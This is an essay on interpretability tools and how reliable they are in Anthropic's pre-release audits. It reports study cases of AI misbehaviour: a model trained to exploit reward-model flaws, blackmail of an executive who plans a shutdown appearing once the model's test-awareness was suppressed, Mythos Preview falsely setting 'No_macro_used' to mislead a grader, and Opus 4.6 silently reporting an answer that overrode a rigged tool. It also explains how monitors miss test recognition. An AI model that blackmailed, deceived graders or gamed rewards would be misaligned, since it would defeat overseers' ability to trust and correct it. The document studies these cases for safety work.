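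DeepMind continued to work with sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues expected them to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and encouraged research on their specific flaws over further small gains in reconstruction, citing the Matryoshka design as a promising example. DeepMind researchers contributed to the joint post on attribution graphs that August. DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which Neuronpedia now hosts.

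## What Anthropic did with the methods after its own warnings

Anthropic published its papers on attribution graphs in the same month that Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Anthropic later used both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs in safety checks of models before release, although its own researchers had warned against overstating how ready the graphs were for such work.

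### The warning about safety audits

In the *Biology* paper, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that tracing a model's internal reasoning might one day help auditors find deception or covert goals. But they saw "a very significant likelihood" that their present method would miss the computation that mattered. They thought a search that found nothing wrong should count as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

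A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the method would catch the goal 95% of the time, but to about 11% if it would catch it half the time. Nobody knew the real rate, and the researchers had little reason to assume it was high, since they had gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

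The same paper reports a partial success. Other Anthropic researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these flaws that was active on all 100 short messages formatted as a chatbot conversation, but on only 1 of the 100 without that format. Suppressing this and similar features cut the model's chance of adding an unrequested verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

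The method worked less well when a user asked for the best ingredient for soup and the model answered "Chocolate". The features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly to that answer. Most of the support for it came from ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. The researchers also knew the hidden goal before they began looking, which a real auditor would not.

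### Three accounts of the same limits

On the day the papers appeared, Anthropic also published a post for general readers, saying the method sheds light on "a part of what happens" inside Claude. A month later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* for more research and for government policies to give it time.

| | Technical paper | General-audience post | Amodei's essay |
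|---|---|---|---|
| How often the graphs help | About a quarter of prompts tried | Not given | Not given |
| How much they explain | A small fraction of the mechanisms, even in successful cases | A fraction of the computation, even on short prompts | A small number of circuits found, out of perhaps millions |
| Whether the steps are real | The graph may include steps the model doesn't take | Some mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools | Not discussed |
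| What finding no problem means | Very modest evidence of safety | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| What comes next | Probably significantly different methods | Better methods and help from AI in reading the results | Reliable detection of most problems, as a goal for 2027 |

The post is a fair summary for its length. Anthropic admitted in it that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words. But it leaves out how often the method fails and why a clean result proves little.

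Amodei described the goal of the research as an "MRI for AI" that could find a tendency to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this goal within 5 to 10 years, but worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The limits he mentioned were of scale. Researchers had found few circuits, and only a small fraction of the billion or more concepts that even a small model may contain. More of the same work could fix that, but it might not fix the problems he left out, such as graphs with steps the model never takes.

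Amodei also overstated the number of features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He wrote that it was over 30 million, but most of those were dead, which left about 12 million.

### Activation Oracles

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and doubted that cross-layer transcoders were the best long-term way to describe a model. Nearly nine months later, in December 2025, Anthropic published work on Activation Oracles, which don't break a model into features.

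An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers start with activations from text they already know something about, for example that an instruction told the chatbot to discuss quantum mechanics. They give the oracle these activations with a question and train it to produce the known answer. They can then ask it about activations whose content they don't know. In one test, the oracle extracted a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

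Anthropic contrasted oracles with its "mainline approach", which tries to understand the model's computations by decomposing them. With an oracle, researchers don't have to label features or decide which ones matter, and the oracle improves as its training data grows in size and variety. But researchers get no account of the steps by which the model reached its answer.

It is also hard to tell where an oracle's answers come from, because an oracle may recover some of the original text from the activation and then answer like anyone who had read it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that an oracle could not identify what a model was confused about when a logic puzzle lacked key information. On topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle mostly repeated what it had learned in its own training. It did better on narrower tasks, such as detecting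 that someone had subtly altered the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data only modestly reduced invented and vague answers.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues described a way to get written explanations of activations without asking questions or knowing any answers. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction, and the oracles confidently made things up. They thought an oracle could use the question to guess an answer.

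A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a short explanation. The reconstructor sees only that explanation and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

This is the same reconstruction error that a sparse autoencoder minimises, but here the information has to pass through a few hundred words of text instead of a few active features.

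This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After that, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60 to 80%. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The 20 to 40% still unexplained is similar to the gap in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, although the models and measurements differ.

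Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give limits of older methods as reasons for the new one. They write that sparse autoencoder features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps", that someone has to work out what each feature means, and that using a fixed set of features limits what can be expressed. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), mentions only the work of interpretation, calling the older tools' outputs "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret".

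The explanations are easier to read, but some of their claims are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more likely to be true if they described the general theme of a text rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not lower it.

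These checks cover only claims about the text, which researchers can compare with the original. They have no such record of the model's internal reasoning. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to do that, and its typical failure is to leave something out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge further limits:

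- An NLA describes what an activation contains at one point, not the algorithm that produced it.
- Some information may have no form that a model can put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.
- Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so reading every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws in reward models. An AI agent had to find the single motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model flaws that connected the habits.

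This improves on the older tools, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. By the earlier calculation, if a method that catches 15% of hidden goals finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only from 20% to 17.5%.

The test was also easier than a real audit, because with a new model nobody knows in advance which layer will reveal a problem. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for the flaws. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never the general idea. The NLA the researchers evaluated for Claude Opus 4.6 reads a layer at that depth.

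### The Jacobian lens

Two months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a method that takes much less compute to run and produces only lists of words. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Anthropic's researchers looked for something in Claude that plays a similar role, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

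Their Jacobian lens measures how an activation at one layer affects the words a model might produce later. For each layer, they calculate how small changes in the residual stream affect its final state at the same and later positions, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. If *J* is the resulting table and *W* is the matrix that turns the final state into word scores, the lens reads an activation *h* as

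lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

where norm rescales the values. The output is a ranking of single tokens.

The averaging determines what the lens can detect. Suppose one direction in the activations raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one context and by 1 in another. Its average effect is 2, so "spider" appears in the lens. If another direction raises the score by 4 in one context and lowers it by 4 in another, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it, even though it strongly affects the score in both contexts.

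On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the model, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. That swap is stronger evidence than a readable label because it had the right effect on all four questions.

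The lens needs no dictionary, and nobody has to work out a feature's meaning from examples. Its readings are less likely than an NLA's to include invented details, because they come from a fixed calculation on the model's own weights. The researchers mention these advantages when they compare methods, but they present the lens as a complement to the older tools, and a question from neuroscience led them to it.

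They also list many limits of the lens. It can't name a concept that has no single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present but not how they relate. Some readings make no sense, and readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

The most serious gap for safety work is that the lens may miss practised behaviour. When the researchers removed the patterns that the lens detects, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Practised behaviour therefore seems to bypass these patterns, and the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might do so too if training had reinforced it enough. They "do not feel comfortable" claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model. This resembles the 2025 warning about a different method.

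### What the release audits examined

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an alignment assessment that included putting the model in unusual and extreme scenarios. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and interpretability might help with this problem.

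A later experiment on Sonnet 4.5 supports this concern. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Suppression can have side effects, so the result doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would act in a real case, but it does make the original behaviour less reassuring.

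In the abstract of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" Activation Oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the model. The sentence contains no caution other than the word "experimented". Researchers have since described some of the investigations in more detail.

In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations referred to the user as a native Russian speaker long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They checked the data and found such examples, so the NLA's errors hardly matter here.

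Another case is less well supported. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and required it to use a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the mismatch. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 already active on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn in this case study that NLAs invent details, but they don't mention the known problems with attribution graphs.

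The researchers also had to decide whether the model had meant to deceive the user. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion depends on the NLA's explanations not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues had called that kind of evidence weak.

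The researchers' results show that an NLA can miss a model's recognition that it is being tested. They measured how often Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test by applying the NLA to 50 random tokens from each response. They found signs of recognition in 16% of cases on a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it, and in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. But in the blackmail scenario, the NLA detected recognition less often than the model stated it, and missed it even at tokens next to the statement. Sampling adds to the misses, because if only 1% of the tokens in a response reveal recognition, a sample of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures only to compare tests, and they plan to include this check in future audits.

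Anthropic also examined sparse autoencoder features in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and guilt over wrongdoing. The researchers used gradients to find which features had a causal effect on the model's behaviour.

In one training task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about misleading one. The false statement is visible in the code, but the motive comes from the NLA and is much harder to check.

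Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for support in a simpler test on Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, turned the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to adjust the model, which then gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the explanation captured something the model used. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and it did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

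### How far the warnings guided the work

The disclosures seem to have influenced the direction of Anthropic's research. Lindsey and colleagues predicted a change of method in the same paper that described the failures. Within about four months, other members of the team had published the repair for attention and the notes on faithfulness. The NLA researchers later gave coverage gaps as one reason for trying a new approach. In the audits, researchers also mostly followed the spirit of the warning by using the tools to suggest explanations and often looking for independent evidence.

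But none of the three newer methods repairs attribution graphs. They describe what a model's activations contain and don't trace how the model gets from one step to the next, so Anthropic partly worked around the old limits instead of removing them. It also kept developing the older tools, including the turn-averaged autoencoders of June 2026. The shift towards near-term safety work that Lindsey described in December might have led Anthropic to the newer methods even if the older ones had had fewer faults.

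The less favourable reading is that Anthropic used the tools in safety assessments before it had fixed the problems it had warned about. It used attribution graphs on Opus 4.6 less than a year after the warning, and had published no new estimate of how often they succeed or how often they miss a dangerous computation. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. This is useful evidence about the audit as a whole, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, and a model that hides its aims would be harder to catch.

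Both readings are consistent with the record, because the tools can be useful before they are reliable. One good lead was enough to find the bad translations in Opus 4.6's training data. But ruling out deceptive intent in a model requires a method that rarely misses it, and Anthropic has not shown that it has one.

Even the value of the leads is uncertain. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help AI agents predict how a model's behaviour changes when someone edits the prompt. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Three of the paper's four researchers had also worked on NLAs.
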